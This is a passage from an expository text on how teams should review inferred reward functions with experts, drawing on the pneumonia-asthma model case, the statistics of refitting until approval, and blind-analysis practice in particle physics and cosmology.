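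Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The prediction of lower risk was accurate for patients who received that care. But a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, they gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per feature. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they had no way to know what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see that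 weight and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate readable model, made mostly of separate curves like those in the additive hypotension reward, to data on 14,199 of these patients. It showed the asthma pattern again and appeared to show that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered risk. They suspected that these two patterns had the same cause as the asthma one. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers in the 1990s had missed the chest-pain pattern because the rule-based system had no rule about it. Experts had noticed the asthma pattern only because that system happened to show it.

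The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no recorded values in that range, apparently because the hospital coded normal heart rates as zero. A clinician who gave a medical explanation for the flat section would have been wrong.

Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. That is sensible for a model used to decide who needs a hospital bed, but an edited weight in an inferred reward no longer describes what the demonstrators wanted. A weight can match the records and still be a bad guide to action, as with the drivers who crossed pits, so the team should keep the original and label the edited version as a recommendation.

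### Refitting until the weights look right

After an objection, a team will naturally change something and fit the reward again. If a wrong fit looks sensible 20 percent of the time, the probability that at least one of five independent wrong fits does is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

In the earlier example with the same 20 percent rate, one approval raised the chance that a reward is sound from 50 to 83 percent. If the team can try up to five times, and its fits are either all sound or all wrong, an approval raises that chance only to 60 percent. This figure assumes that refits are independent, which real ones are not. A team that knows what the reviewer dislikes can make approval almost certain by constraining the disputed sign.

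In an example Kennedy gives from finance, researchers expected bad weather to depress share prices. When they defined bad weather as complete cloud cover with humidity above 70 percent, prices appeared to rise. When they redefined it as cloud cover above 80 percent or humidity outside the range of 25 to 75 percent, prices appeared to fall. Anyone who stopped there would have had the expected sign and a reasonable-sounding definition.

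Teams also tend to stop looking for mistakes once they like the result. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes physicists who search for bugs when a measurement disagrees with theory and stop when it agrees. Economists have done the same. Kennedy recounts how Levitt reported in 1997 that police reduce crime, as most people would expect. McCrary later noticed that Levitt had multiplied where he should have divided, and the corrected analysis showed no significant effect.

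Leamer (2015), in *S values Conventional measures of the sturdiness of the signs regression coefficients*, asks whether an equation is less reliable if someone found it after 1,000 trials instead of one, since the equation is the same. A learned reward also fits the records equally well either way, but the expert's approval is weaker evidence if the team kept revising the reward until the expert approved it. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many versions the team made.

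A team should still take objections seriously. Kennedy recommends treating a wrong sign as a reason to investigate, and distinguishes rethinking the theory from mechanically adjusting a model to fit the data. A weight that looks wrong doesn't justify a new fit by itself, but a reversed unit or a missing feature does, because the team can demonstrate the fault without pointing to the disputed weight.

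### Blind analysis

Physicists reduce this problem through blind analysis, in which they hide the answer from themselves while they decide how to calculate it. In 2015, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt the method. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that a computer adds noise or a bias to the results, or scrambles their labels, so researchers make their choices without knowing which hypothesis those choices favor. They can do more analysis after seeing the real results, but must report it as "post-blind" and therefore less credible.

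Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, describes how the KTeV experiment did this. Its program displayed

hidden value = ±1 × true value + C

where the program chose the sign and the constant C at random and kept both secret. The physicists could see whether a change to the analysis affected the result, but not whether it moved the result toward the value they expected.

A team fitting a linear reward could do something similar. After the team checks the features and their units, a colleague replaces the feature names with codes and flips the signs of some features at random. If the weights can take either sign, flipping a feature's sign also flips its weight's sign and leaves the fit unchanged. The team then chooses the penalties, the starting values and when to stop training, based only on how well the model fits new records and how stable the weights are. It freezes those choices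 before the colleague restores the names. For a cost map, the team could rely on path scores without looking at images of the map.

Golub (*Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, 2023) objects that there is little evidence of bias in physics and that blinding makes errors harder to find. KTeV had to reveal its hidden sign early to study its errors properly. Roodman offers some evidence of bias, a set of particle measurements that agreed more closely than 98.5 percent of such sets would by chance, but concedes that no single measurement was suspect. The case for blinding is stronger in reward reviews, where researchers have openly explained away odd results from their own models. Golub's concern about finding errors still applies, since a coded list would hide a fault as obvious as the missing heart rates.

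Recent cosmology projects show how blinding is done now. In *KiDS-Legacy* (2026), someone outside the core team held the key to the encrypted data, and the team analyzed the real measurements alongside altered copies without knowing which were which. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026), the team set its tests in advance and made a change while still blind, after which every test passed. Blinding can also fail, and *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) reports that its main authors accidentally learned the results near the end and found a bug only after the official unblinding. They reran the analysis and disclosed both events.

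Blind analysis cannot cover the expert review itself, because reviewers have to see the named weights. The team therefore also needs a limit on revisions, such as two, and a fresh panel for the final version, because reviewers whose objections shaped the reward have helped to design it. Similarly, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that a fully blind result in physics must leave out any early data that helped to define the analysis.

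With two revisions, the first panel sees up to three versions and has a 49 percent chance of approving at least one wrong fit. If a fresh panel independently approves 20 percent of wrong fits, the chance that one passes both panels is about 10 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because panels with the same training tend to miss the same errors. The fresh panel should make its own predictions before it sees anything. If it rejects the reward, the team should publish the rejection instead of recruiting a third panel.

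### What to report

*The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) is a good model for reporting. It sets out the original blinding plan, the changes made before unblinding with the reasons for them, and the changes made afterward. A report on a reward review should state:

- who the reviewers were, including their training, their links to the demonstrators and the research team, and which panel they sat on
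- what they saw, including the units, color scales and fit scores, and what the team hid from them
- what they predicted, including the items on which they had no expectation
- every version they saw, what changed between versions and why, and how many other versions the team tried
- each objection, the tests that followed and the outcome

The last item is easiest to read as a table. These entries are hypothetical:

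| Objection | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More urine output should be better, not worse | Checked the coding | Found a reversed column, corrected it in version 2 |
| Creatinine should matter less than blood pressure | Refitted with the reviewer's value | Equal fit, so the records do not settle it |
| Doctors act before blood pressure falls this low | Added bedside notes for 200 patients and refitted | No change, unresolved |

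Unresolved objections belong in the report too. Kennedy advises researchers who cannot explain a wrong sign to try to publish it, because such puzzles have often led economists to improve their theories.
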